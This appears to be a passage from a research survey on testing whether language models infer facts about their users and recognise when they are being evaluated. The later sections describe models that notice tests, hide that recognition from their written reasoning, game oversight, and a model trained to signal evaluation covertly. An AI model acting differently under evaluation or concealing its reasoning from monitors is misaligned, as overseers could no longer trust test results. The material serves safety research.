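Another approach does not use labels for the user. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of dialogues that differed only in whether the user gave cues to a demographic group, such as cultural references or slang. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films. The researchers compared the activations within each pair and measured how much the recommendations changed, using 50 pairs for each of nine groups.

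Larger differences in activations tended to go with larger changes in the films. For cues associated with Black users, the correlation with the change in plot descriptions ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across five models. The highest correlation for any group was 0.87. Cues associated with white users produced no significant change in any model, and their correlations were at most 0.34.

They next averaged the differences to get a direction *v* of length 1 for each attribute, and reduced the activations along it:

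h′ = h − α(v · h)v.

With α = 1, this removes the component along *v*. The researchers went up to α = 5, which turns a component of 1 into −4, so the strongest "removals" are closer to steering in the opposite direction.

The films sometimes changed as intended. In dialogues with cues to both race and gender, reducing Mistral's gender direction lowered the share of films with gender-stereotyped content by 17 percentage points and left race-stereotyped content almost unchanged. But across 18 such tests on three models, the targeted content fell significantly in only seven, and content stereotyped by the other attribute stayed the same in just three of those. In Qwen3-8B, reducing the race direction in dialogues with cues to race and age lowered both kinds of stereotyped content, by 13 and 10 points.

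Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate an inferred demographic from the topic of the cue. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the network represents the user as Black, or because the conversation is already about Black culture. The direction affects the recommendations, but it could do so even if the network had no user model.

### Belief Self-Distillation

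Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, use the network's own answers as labels. They argue that only the network's view of the user matters for this purpose, not who the user really is. They call the answers "beliefs", which, unlike an ideal observer's belief states, can be poor inferences from the conversation.

The method uses two copies of the same frozen network, a *teacher* and a *student*. It works as follows.

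1. Choose the attributes and their possible values. Holmov and colleagues used 13, including gender, income, trust in AI and intent.
2. Give the network a conversation and a multiple-choice question about the user. Record its probabilities for the answers, then repeat with other wordings and with the options in different positions. The average is the target, *b*.
3. Give the teacher the conversation without the question, and record its activations *h* at one layer, at the last token.
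4. Compress them into a *user vector* with a trainable table of numbers A, so that v = Ah. In Llama-3.1-8B, this turns 4,096 activations into 128 numbers.
5. Give the student only the question. Use a second trainable table, B, to add the user vector to its activations at the same layer: h′ = h + Bv.
6. Adjust A and B until the student's answers match the target.

The training loss is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the student's probabilities b̂ are from the target:

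D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b log₂(b / b̂).

Suppose the target assigns an 80% probability to the user having gone to university. The loss is 0.28 bits if the student outputs 50%, and 0.01 bits if it outputs 75%. The student never receives the conversation, so any information that helps it match the target for a particular user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

The researchers trained A and B on about 50,000 texts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and adversarial prompts. They then tested whether they could read the network's answers from the user vector and change them by editing the vector.

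They measured reading with *macro-F1*. For each possible value, F1 combines the share of the probe's readings of that value that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, and it suits lopsided data. For example, Llama's preferred answer was "university" for 94% of the conversations. A probe that always read "university" would be 94% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.48 because it would score zero on "school". Probes on Llama's user vector had a macro-F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full activations and 0.32 for random vectors, so the compression lost little of what probes could read.

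To change an answer, the researchers took the difference between the average user vectors for two values, such as male and female, and added it through B. Ordinary steering used the same kind of difference, calculated from the full activations. For each method, the researchers chose the best strength from a shared range, excluding strengths that too often left the network unable to answer. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

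| Network | User vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The edits were only partly selective. Editing one attribute in Llama changed its answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average, nearly three times as often as a random vector changed a targeted answer. Some of this *leakage* may be reasonable, since someone who learns that a user is rich might also revise their guess about the user's education. A tester could estimate how much is reasonable by measuring how the network's answers about the two attributes vary together across ordinary conversations. Leakage beyond that would suggest that the edit changes more than the intended attribute.

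### From explicit cues to natural conversation

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on statements about the user works when the user makes no such statement. Following Neplenbroek and colleagues, they put sentences such as "I don't have much money" in front of ordinary requests, trained probes on the resulting activations, and tested the probes on natural conversations. The table gives macro-F1 on Llama, where guessing would score about 0.34.

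| Probe trained on | Explicit cues | Natural conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues, full activations | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Network's answers, full activations | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Network's answers, user vector | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.43 is a serious reason for caution about earlier probes. A near-perfect score on "I'm a woman" doesn't show that a probe can detect what a network infers from an ordinary question about dinner. The results for Qwen and OLMo were similar.

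Several differences between the two tests make the drop hard to interpret, though. The explicit-cue test used new requests but the same four fixed phrasings of each value as in training, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognising sentences it had already seen. The labels also differed, because a correct reading matched what the user had stated in the explicit-cue test and the network's own answers in natural conversation. A low score on natural conversation could mean that the probe misread the activations, or that the network's answers didn't reflect the state the probe had learned to read.

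Part of the drop may also come from a shifted threshold. The explicit-cue probe had an AUC of 0.66 on natural conversation, so it still ranked users somewhat better than chance even though its classifications were often wrong.

The 89.5% on Reddit comments is consistent with the results from Holmov and colleagues, because those probes were trained on whole role-played conversations and predicted only gender. Holmov and colleagues averaged over 13 attributes, some as vague as whether a user prefers intuitive or empirical evidence. To isolate the effect of natural language, a tester could keep the attribute and kind of label fixed and vary only how the cue appears: stated in a familiar phrase, stated in a new phrase, implied by one detail, and finally left to emerge over an ordinary conversation.

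### The circularity of the network's own answers

Belief Self-Distillation trains A and B to reproduce multiple-choice answers, and the main steering test then counts changes in multiple-choice answers. The test uses new conversations but the same questions. The 78% and 21% therefore partly compare a method trained on the test's questions with ordinary steering, which had no such training. The result doesn't establish that the user vector is closer to whatever guides the network's ordinary replies.

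Because the options change position during training, the user vector can't succeed just by making the letter A more likely. It has to carry some information about the content of the answer.

The labels introduce a second circularity because they record the network's own answers to questions about the user. The network may infer this information only when asked. It might also give a default answer while still adapting its responses to the user. For example, Llama favored "university" in 94% of conversations, but it could still write more simply for some of those users.

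A tester can break both circles by measuring something not used in the training. Suppose the network answers 200 medical questions that contain no clues about the user, and its answers average a reading grade level of 11.0. The tester edits the user vector from "university" to "school", and the average falls to 8.2. A random edit of the same size lowers it only to 10.8. In this invented example, the vector affects how the network writes for the user. If the average had stayed at 11.0 while most multiple-choice answers about the user changed, the vector would control only what the network answers about the user.

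Holmov and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. In their examples, an edit changed a story's main character or a film recommendation. When they shifted Llama's representation of the user's intent toward benign, it refused the same harmful requests less often. Changing the user's represented gender had no more effect than a random edit. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* similarly reports that a network's internal representation of the user predicts whether it will refuse.

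This result isn't circular, because refusal wasn't part of the training objective. It is less certain what the direction represents. Many of the training examples of bad intent were adversarial prompts, and the network may have output "adversarial" because the request was harmful, regardless of what it represented about the user. Testing the same request after different earlier messages from the user would help distinguish a representation of the user from one of the request's harmfulness.

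### The mum of three

Probe scores can mislead even when the probe has found a real direction. In an informal test on Llama-3.2-3B, a gender probe of the kind Chen and colleagues built put the chance that the user was male at 50% for a message containing "as a mum of three". The scores for other messages suggest that the network had not missed this obvious clue.

| Message | Score for "male" | Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) | Shift from neutral |
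|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 94% | 2.75 | – |
| "As a dad of three" | 99.6% | 5.5 | +2.75 |
| "As a mum of three" | 50% | 0 | −2.75 |

The two phrases changed the odds by the same factor, about 16, in opposite directions. The mother's score fell to 50% because the probe started at 94%, and the father's barely seemed to move because it was already near the top of the scale. Comparing the percentage changes would make the network seem seven or eight times as responsive to "mum" as to "dad", and looking only at the final scores would suggest that it recognises fathers but not mothers.

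Skewed defaults are common. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma drifted toward "child" in neutral conversations that gave no age. The age probe in *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* also overwhelmingly predicted "child", regardless of the user. In Holmov and colleagues' study, the average user vector corresponded to a middle-income European man, which they attribute partly to the conversations they used.

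A default can come from the network or from the probe. Training a probe sets a direction and a starting value, and the starting value depends on the mix of users in the training data. A short neutral question may also be unlike anything in that data, so its score can be almost anything. The tester can separate these causes by retraining the probe with a different mix of users and checking whether the default changes.

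A tester should therefore score a matched neutral message first and report the shift in log-odds alongside the percentage. The shift shows whether the network registered the clue, but the default still matters if the network's behaviour depends on the total of the default and the shift. The tester can check this by steering the neutral message by −2.75 along the probe's direction and comparing the answer with the one the mother received. If the two answers are alike and still resemble those given to men, the network is treating her according to a default that her message didn't fully overcome.

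## Test for a user model from the answers

A tester without access to the activations can either ask the system to guess facts about a user, or change the clues it receives about the user and compare its answers.

### Ask who wrote a text

The easiest test is to show the system some text and ask about the author. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and essays from dating profiles written in 2012. The prompt contained about 300 words of essay text, a question such as whether the author was male or female, and an instruction to answer in one word.

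| Trait | Guessing from population shares | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 did well on the first three traits. On sexual orientation, it did worse than someone who always answered "straight". Removing profiles with gendered words lowered its accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%, so obvious giveaways don't explain its success there. The profiles might have been in GPT-3.5's training data, so the researchers also tested it on student essays that were too recent to have been included. Its accuracy on gender was still 80%.

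These results show that the system can make such guesses when asked, but not that it does so unasked. The questions were also about the author of a quoted text, not the current user, and *Language Models Model Us* points out that chat training may give the current user a special role. A tester could submit the same essay once as the user's own and once as a friend's, and each time ask the system to guess facts about the user. If the guesses are equally confident, the system is probably describing the text rather than the user.

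### Send matched requests

To find out whether a system adapts without being asked, a tester can send the same request many times and change only one cue about the user. Requests with the same right answer for everyone are the easiest to score. For example, *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses factual questions.

The largest recent test of this kind is by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*. They ran two Claude models inside Claude Code, a programming tool that gives the model the email address on the user's account. They invented or looked up addresses for 280 users and added a note with each user's name and occupation. There were 70 users in each of four groups:

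- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans, also invented, who served as the baseline.

Every user sent about 100 identical requests per task. The user's identity was irrelevant to every task. Claude had to say how confident it was that, in an ethical dilemma, it would act as it had just said it would, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer, or respond to a potentially harmful request.

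For the well-known AI people, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, its estimated chance of solving problems fell by 1.5 points, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer explains part of the effect and the recognised name explains more of it.

Results differ greatly between users. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often. The suspicion figure is much less certain, because with 100 requests, chance alone gives one user's suspicion rate a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, compared with 0.45 points for confidence. With 280 users, a few will also look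 unusual by luck. A tester would need about 700 requests from each of two users to detect a 3-point difference in suspicion between them at two standard errors.

Claude rarely mentioned the user in its *reasoning*, the text that many models write before answering. Zhong and colleagues found such a mention in only 118 of the 14,066 trials they checked, though they could see only summaries of some of this reasoning, which may have left mentions out. The shift in confidence remained when they switched reasoning off, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes there.

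They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the models' confidence in 22 cases, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning, and GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning texts. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%. A tester who only reads the reasoning would miss most of these shifts in the newest GPT and Claude models.

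### Count the bits in the answers

Average differences depend on the scale the tester picks, such as reading grade or confidence. Mutual information gives a common scale. Suppose a nurse and a florist are equally likely to send a request, and the tester trains a classifier to tell from the answer which of them asked. On new answers it is right 80% of the time. With U for the user, A for the answer and Û for the classifier's guess,

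I(U; A) ≥ I(U; Û) ≥ 1 − h(0.8) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits,

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

The first step follows from the data-processing inequality because the classifier computes its guess from the answer. For the second step, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the user before the guess is known. Once it is known, the only uncertainty left is whether it is right, which is at most 0.722 bits.

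The true figure may be higher. If the classifier correctly labelled every answer to the nurse and 60% of those to the florist, it would still be right 80% of the time, but its guesses would contain 0.396 bits of information. A better classifier might also detect differences that this one missed.

The 80% is an estimate. With 200 test answers, its standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a cautious tester would use about 74.5%, which guarantees only 0.18 bits. A classifier that is right 51% of the time guarantees almost no information (0.0003 bits), even if millions of answers confirm the 51%.

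Three precautions keep the figure honest:

- Split the training and test data by whole request, just as a tester splits a probe's data by whole game or conversation.
- Remove phrases that repeat the cue, such as "as a nurse, you'll know". They make classification easy but say little about how the rest of the answer changed.
- Run the whole procedure with two groups of answers to the same user. The classifier should be right about half the time.

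### Why adaptation is not yet a user model

The 0.278 bits show that the answers depend on who is asking, but not that the system has a user model. A system without one could produce just as many bits by using longer words whenever a message contains "mg".

A result of 0 bits would not show that a user model is absent either, because a system may form an impression of the user that does not show in the answer. In an informal test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one user had mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another had mentioned double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both asked the same question about salary. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second, so a matched test on salary advice alone would have found almost no difference. But when asked afterwards to estimate their incomes, it put the first at $800,000 or more and the second at around $85,000.

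### Separate a user model from a reaction to words

If a system represents the user as medically trained, its answers should depend little on which cue indicated the training. The representation should also affect later requests that share no words with the cue, and it should change when the user corrects it. An invented example shows how the predictions differ. Each conversation ends with the same plainly worded question about cholesterol, and the figures are the reading grade of the answer.

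| Earlier in the conversation | System with a user model | System that reacts to "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| "I'm a nurse" | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| A complaint about a double shift on the ward | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| "My neighbour is a nurse" | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| "I'm a nurse", then "Sorry, that was my sister typing. I'm a florist" | 9.2 | 11.5 |

A tester who tried only the first two rows couldn't tell the systems apart.

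#### Different cues for the same trait

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tried this on seven models. They conveyed a user's age, gender or race in six ways. Four used a name or an outright statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions). The other two used an earlier conversation, written by a real person or a language model. The requests covered medical, legal and salary advice, among other subjects.

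The correlations between answers under different cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. This isn't good evidence for a user model, because some jobs pay more than others whoever asks, so the salary recommendations of a system that ignored the user completely would correlate even more highly. A tester should subtract the answer given without any cue from each answer given with one, then compare what is left.

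Weeber and colleagues also tested whether groups of users got different answers, and the results depended on the cue. Across 24 combinations of task and trait, stating the trait in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20, real conversations did so in 9, and names in the system prompt in only 1. Of the nine combinations where real conversations produced differences, only two showed exactly the same differences with any other cue. Older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age.

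They conclude that the models don't appear to connect a user's conversations, or even the user's name, to the models' internal representations of explicit descriptions. The counts alone don't establish this. A name may be too weak a clue for the model to infer anything, and an effect can be significant for one cue and just miss significance for another. The conversation topics may also have affected the results, since each group had five conversations and no one controlled what they were about.

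On two tasks, conversation histories often raised the scores for Black users and lowered those for white users, while outright statements of race did the opposite. These reversals are harder to explain, because a single representation of race that always affected the answer in the same way couldn't produce both. However, a model could also treat an outright statement as a request for tailored advice.

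Before comparing effects, a tester should therefore use a separate copy of the conversation to check that the system can infer the trait from each cue. If it can't infer the trait from a cue, the tester can't use that cue to test what the system does with the trait.

Two cues can change a model's answers in the same direction for different reasons. Zhong and colleagues gave fictional employees of AI companies a job description that involved testing Claude for misaligned behaviour. This lowered Claude's confidence by 3.8 points, more than the average famous name did. With reasoning switched off, the effect of the job description fell to 45% of its original size, while the effect of famous names kept at least 80%, so the two cues apparently work through partly different mechanisms.

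#### Unrelated requests

If an effect appears only when the request resembles the cue, the model may just be continuing the topic. The requests in Zhong and colleagues' study had no connection to the user's name or job, so topic continuation is unlikely to explain the shifts they found. The shifts could still be a reaction to a particular name. A third-party control, in which the note gives the same name to the user's colleague, would help test for this.

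A user's trait should affect only the answers it is relevant to. Medical training, for example, should change an explanation of cholesterol but not directions to the station. If the directions also become more technical, the system may be copying the style of the earlier messages. Holding the last request fixed doesn't prevent this, because the earlier messages are still part of the input. Pasting in the same messages as something a friend wrote would control for it.

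#### Contrary evidence

New evidence about the user should be able to reverse the effect, but a change of style alone is a poor test. If a user who has been writing like a doctor starts writing like a child, even a system that reacts only to the latest words will change its answers.

A correction is more informative when it explains why the earlier cue was misleading. Suppose the user adds, "I copied that from my doctor's letter and don't understand it." A system that reacts to vocabulary should stay technical or become more so, because the message contains another medical word, while a system that models the user should write more simply. The tester can send the cholesterol question after the correction and compare the answer with a baseline from a conversation that never contained the cue. If the answer is less technical than before the correction but still more technical than the baseline,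 the system might have partly updated its view of the user, or the earlier words might still be affecting its style.

A large enough set of word rules could pass all of these tests. Each new cue makes that less plausible, especially if the tester invents the cues after deciding what the answers should be.

### Check that the system's answers fit together

A user model should give consistent results when a tester probes it in different ways. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) provides a pattern for such a test. *Theory of mind* is the ability to explain and predict behaviour from beliefs and desires. The study concerns minds in general, using characters in short stories rather than the person using the system.

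In one story, a man stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the true contents, his beliefs about them and his tastes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. The second story replaces the fruit with action and romance, and the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Every one of the 243 situations in the first story has a counterpart in the second.

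In each story, GPT-4o's predictions best matched a set of rules for a rational character who weighs beliefs, desires and effort. But its predictions in one story had a correlation of only 0.48 with its predictions in the other. When it instead had to infer the character's mental state from his action, the correlations were 0.78 for beliefs and only 0.18 for desires.

Muchovej and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's predictions of actions with its inferences from actions within each story. They used the predictions to calculate which beliefs and desires GPT-4o should infer from a given action, but its actual inferences didn't match. In a more lenient test, they gave GPT-4o the beliefs and desires it had inferred, and it often failed to predict the original action.

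The correlation of 0.48 may exaggerate the problem. Waiting 85 minutes for a film and walking 50 steps may not be equally inconvenient, so a consistent reasoner could answer the two stories differently. Giving people the same test would show how high a correlation to expect. The study also covers only one model, which the researchers tested in November 2024, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

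The method carries over to users. Suppose a chatbot writes a technical answer 90% of the time when told that the user is medically trained and 30% of the time when told the opposite. If both kinds of user are equally likely, a technical answer should come from a conversation with a trained user with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

The tester shows the chatbot some of its own technical answers, without the users' messages, and asks it how likely it is that each user was trained. Estimates that average about 75% are consistent with the chatbot's behaviour. An average of 50% would mean that the chatbot adapts to users but its judgements about them don't reflect this.

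### Ask the system about its user

The most direct test is to ask the system what it has concluded about the user. In an informal experiment, a researcher asked Llama-3.2-3B whether the user in each of 600 synthetic conversations was a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult. The model overwhelmingly answered "child", even though probes could predict the age group from its activations with high accuracy. It also did badly when it had to answer with a random code word assigned to each age group.

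"Child" came first in the list of options, and when a reply named several groups, the researcher counted the first. Both could have inflated the number of "child" answers, which weakens the evidence that the model had a user model it couldn't report, although neither explains the failure with code words. A tester should rotate the options and vary the wording, as Holmov and colleagues did. They still warn that the answers may depend on the method of asking.

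Asking can also disturb what the tester wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. After each turn of a conversation, they asked the model to rate its own happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9. They also trained probes for these four states and compared the probe readings from before and after the question.

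The ratings mostly followed the model's state after the question. In the cases where rating and probe clearly rose together, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when read after the question and 2.0% when read before it. The question moved the probe's reading by about 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its reading after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. The match may be closer after the question partly because the activations at that point already encode the number the model is about to give.

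The ratings weren't very specific either. When Martorell and Bianchi asked the model how happy or interested the *user* seemed, its ratings were almost as closely related to its ratings of itself as its ratings of "the assistant" were. A pleasant conversation might reasonably raise the ratings of both the user and the model, but the same pattern would appear if the model were mostly rating the conversation, whoever the question was about.

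These were moods attributed to the model, whereas a user's education doesn't change because someone asks about it, and the evidence for it stays in the text. The order of the test still matters, because the question can prompt the system to infer something it otherwise wouldn't have. The tester should collect the ordinary answer first and put the question in a separate copy of the conversation. Asking the same question about someone else the user has mentioned would show whether the reply is specific to the user.

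The tester can then check whether the reported belief accounts for the answer. Suppose a chatbot explains cholesterol at grade 8 and, in the copy, reports that the user left school early. The tester starts a new conversation that contains only that description and the cholesterol question. If the new answer is also at about grade 8, the report fits the behaviour. If it is at grade 11, something else in the original conversation probably made the answer simple. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a description stated in the prompt can change an answer in ways that the same belief, inferred but not stated, would not.

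## Test whether a system recognises that it is being evaluated

A system that models its environment may be able to tell whether its input comes from a test or from someone with a real need. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. If a system behaves differently in tests, the results can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

Recognition of evaluation is hard to study because the test is part of the situation the system would be modelling. When a tester replays a real user's message, the message becomes part of a test. A system that recognised this would be right, but the tester would mark it wrong because the answer key records where the message originally came from. Asking the system about testing also gives it new evidence that it is being tested. As with user models, the tester has no independent record of what the system took its situation to be.

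### Ask a model to classify transcripts

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts. Guessing would score 0.5. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human baseline as about 0.92.

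Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues built a newer version with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They wrote or adapted 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set of up to five questions for each model. A transcript's score is the share of those questions that the model answers with "test". Across 12 models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest AUC in its family.

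A model could score well just by recognising which model wrote a transcript. If the test transcripts are its own and the real-use ones come from other companies' models, it could tell them apart by writing style. To measure this effect, the researchers had six models judge real-use transcripts produced by the same six models. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The effect persisted even when the judge rewrote the last nine messages. The best control is to take the real-use transcripts from the same model as the test transcripts, or at least from the same family.

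The wording of the question can also suggest the answer. AUC partly protects against this because it depends only on how the transcripts rank, so a question that raises every score equally doesn't change it. A question that mainly raises the scores of ambiguous real conversations would still distort the AUC. The tester can add questions that don't mention testing, such as whether the requester already seems to know what a good answer looks like. One such question, about whether the conversation arose naturally, was in the best set for four of six models.

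Different questions may also measure different facts. On two benchmarks of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind a transcript, but usually did when asked about its origin. Both answers are reasonable if a benchmark contains a real piece of work, so the tester has to decide which fact could plausibly change the system's behaviour.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

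### Count unprompted mentions

The tester can avoid asking by having another model read the system's written reasoning and flag remarks such as "this looks like a test". The UK AI Security Institute used both methods on two Claude models. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give the results:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
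|---|---|---|
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A tester who only counted mentions would conclude that the newer model recognised tests less often. A model that doesn't mention a test in its reasoning may therefore still have recognised it. The 45.5% also needs a baseline, because a model that had become more likely to answer "test" about any conversation would score higher too. The tester should ask the same question after real conversations and compare the rates.

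Counts of mentions need the same comparison. Donnelly and colleagues measured two kinds of mention in the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B:

| Prompts | Suspects the request is a test of its behaviour | Notes that the prompt looks like a test question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| WildChat (real users) | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The 14.0% rate for harmful requests is only 4.5 points above that for real users. With about 200 prompts in each set, a gap that size could be due to chance.

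The rate of mentions also depends on the threshold for counting one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used a judge to score the outputs of six open models from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation). Olmo3-32B had the most mentions, with 6.1% of its outputs above 0. But nearly all of these scored 1, for weak or ambiguous signs, and only 0.13% scored higher.

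System cards from 2026 show no single trend. In May, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, but only modest effects on behaviour. In June, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluation significantly more than earlier models did, and it described Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts *verbalized metagaming*, or written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It separately counts *oversight gaming*, where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The distinction is useful because a model can remark on a test without changing its behaviour.

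The news site Transformer reports that Astra mentioned evaluation much more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. A later fall in mentions of evaluation would therefore be hard to interpret.

How often a model mentions that it is being evaluated can also change during training. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model may have recognised more tests, or it may have become more likely to write down what it recognised. Giving the same classification task to saved versions of the model from each stage of training would help distinguish these explanations.

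### Probe for a test, then change the format

A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B questions such as whether it was being evaluated, each followed once by "yes" and once by "no". They used the average difference in activations between the two answers as a direction for "test".

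On short texts from tests and real use, this direction had an AUC of 0.816. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, and ranking the texts by length or by number of special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598 respectively. However, the researchers chose the best of 80 layers using the same texts, so the 0.816 is probably somewhat too high.

The length and special-character baselines cover only part of what makes a prompt look like a test. Devbunova controlled for layout by having a language model rewrite real users' prompts as exam items, such as multiple-choice questions, and then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using two training sets. The usual set contrasted exam items with casual prompts from real users, while the paired set included both exam and casual layouts in each class. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as tests.

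| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Exam items from benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real users' prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real users' prompts rewritten as exam items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect exam layout. Rewriting the users' prompts in an academic tone without that layout had almost no effect, so formality doesn't explain the result.

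The near-perfect scores from paired training may overstate how well it solves the problem. The conversational test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset, and little in such a line would reveal that anyone was testing the model. The probe may have learned to recognise the dataset. It could also have recognised the style of the model that rewrote the users' prompts, since the original exam items hadn't gone through that model. A stronger control would have one model rewrite both real and test prompts into the same style, then score the probe on datasets it wasn't trained on.

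An exam-style layout is real evidence of a test as well as a nuisance, and a system with a good model of its surroundings would use that evidence. The tester can hold the layout fixed, vary the other evidence, and check whether the result changes.

A probe's readings may also differ from a count of the outputs that mention evaluation. Heidari and colleagues built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts in which they told the model it was talking to either "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". At the best layer, the direction separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models. But its readings barely predicted which outputs would mention evaluation. The rank correlations were below 0.19, and the mutual information was below about 0.06 bits, close to the results for random directions.

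This comparison was unlikely to find a strong relationship. All its prompts came from one benchmark, so there were no real conversations for the probe to distinguish from tests. Mentions of evaluation were also so rare that there was little to predict. Even a perfect predictor could have gained only about 0.34 bits for Olmo3-32B and 0.02 bits for Nemotron3-49B, where mentions were rarest.

### Train a model to signal without explaining

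To check whether a probe can detect when a model recognises an evaluation without saying so, the tester needs another sign of that recognition. Donnelly and colleagues created one by training Qwen3.5-27B in two stages.

1. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they judge that they are under evaluation.
2. They trained it to leave both the symbol and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning, while keeping the symbol in its answers.

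They then told the model that it belonged to this family and added different statements about its situation. The table shows how often it produced the symbol.

| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

The prompts in each row are the same, so the symbol doesn't depend on layout alone. "Deployment" had much less effect than "not an evaluation", perhaps because someone can also test a deployed model.

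The researchers next tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built their detectors from the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. Across four sets of prompts, the best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.66. The best of 22 readings from the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words, reached 0.72. The best reading from Activation Oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.63. All three were near chance on one of the four sets.

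Even the better scores may reflect shortcuts. In another set, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97.

However, the symbol is an imperfect label for recognition. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as looking like test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on those it had identified as possible tests of its behaviour (−0.09). A detector that correctly picked up the second kind of recognition could therefore score badly. The experiment shows that current detectors don't reliably predict this symbol, but it doesn't show that they miss unspoken recognition in general.

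### Steer the supposed recognition

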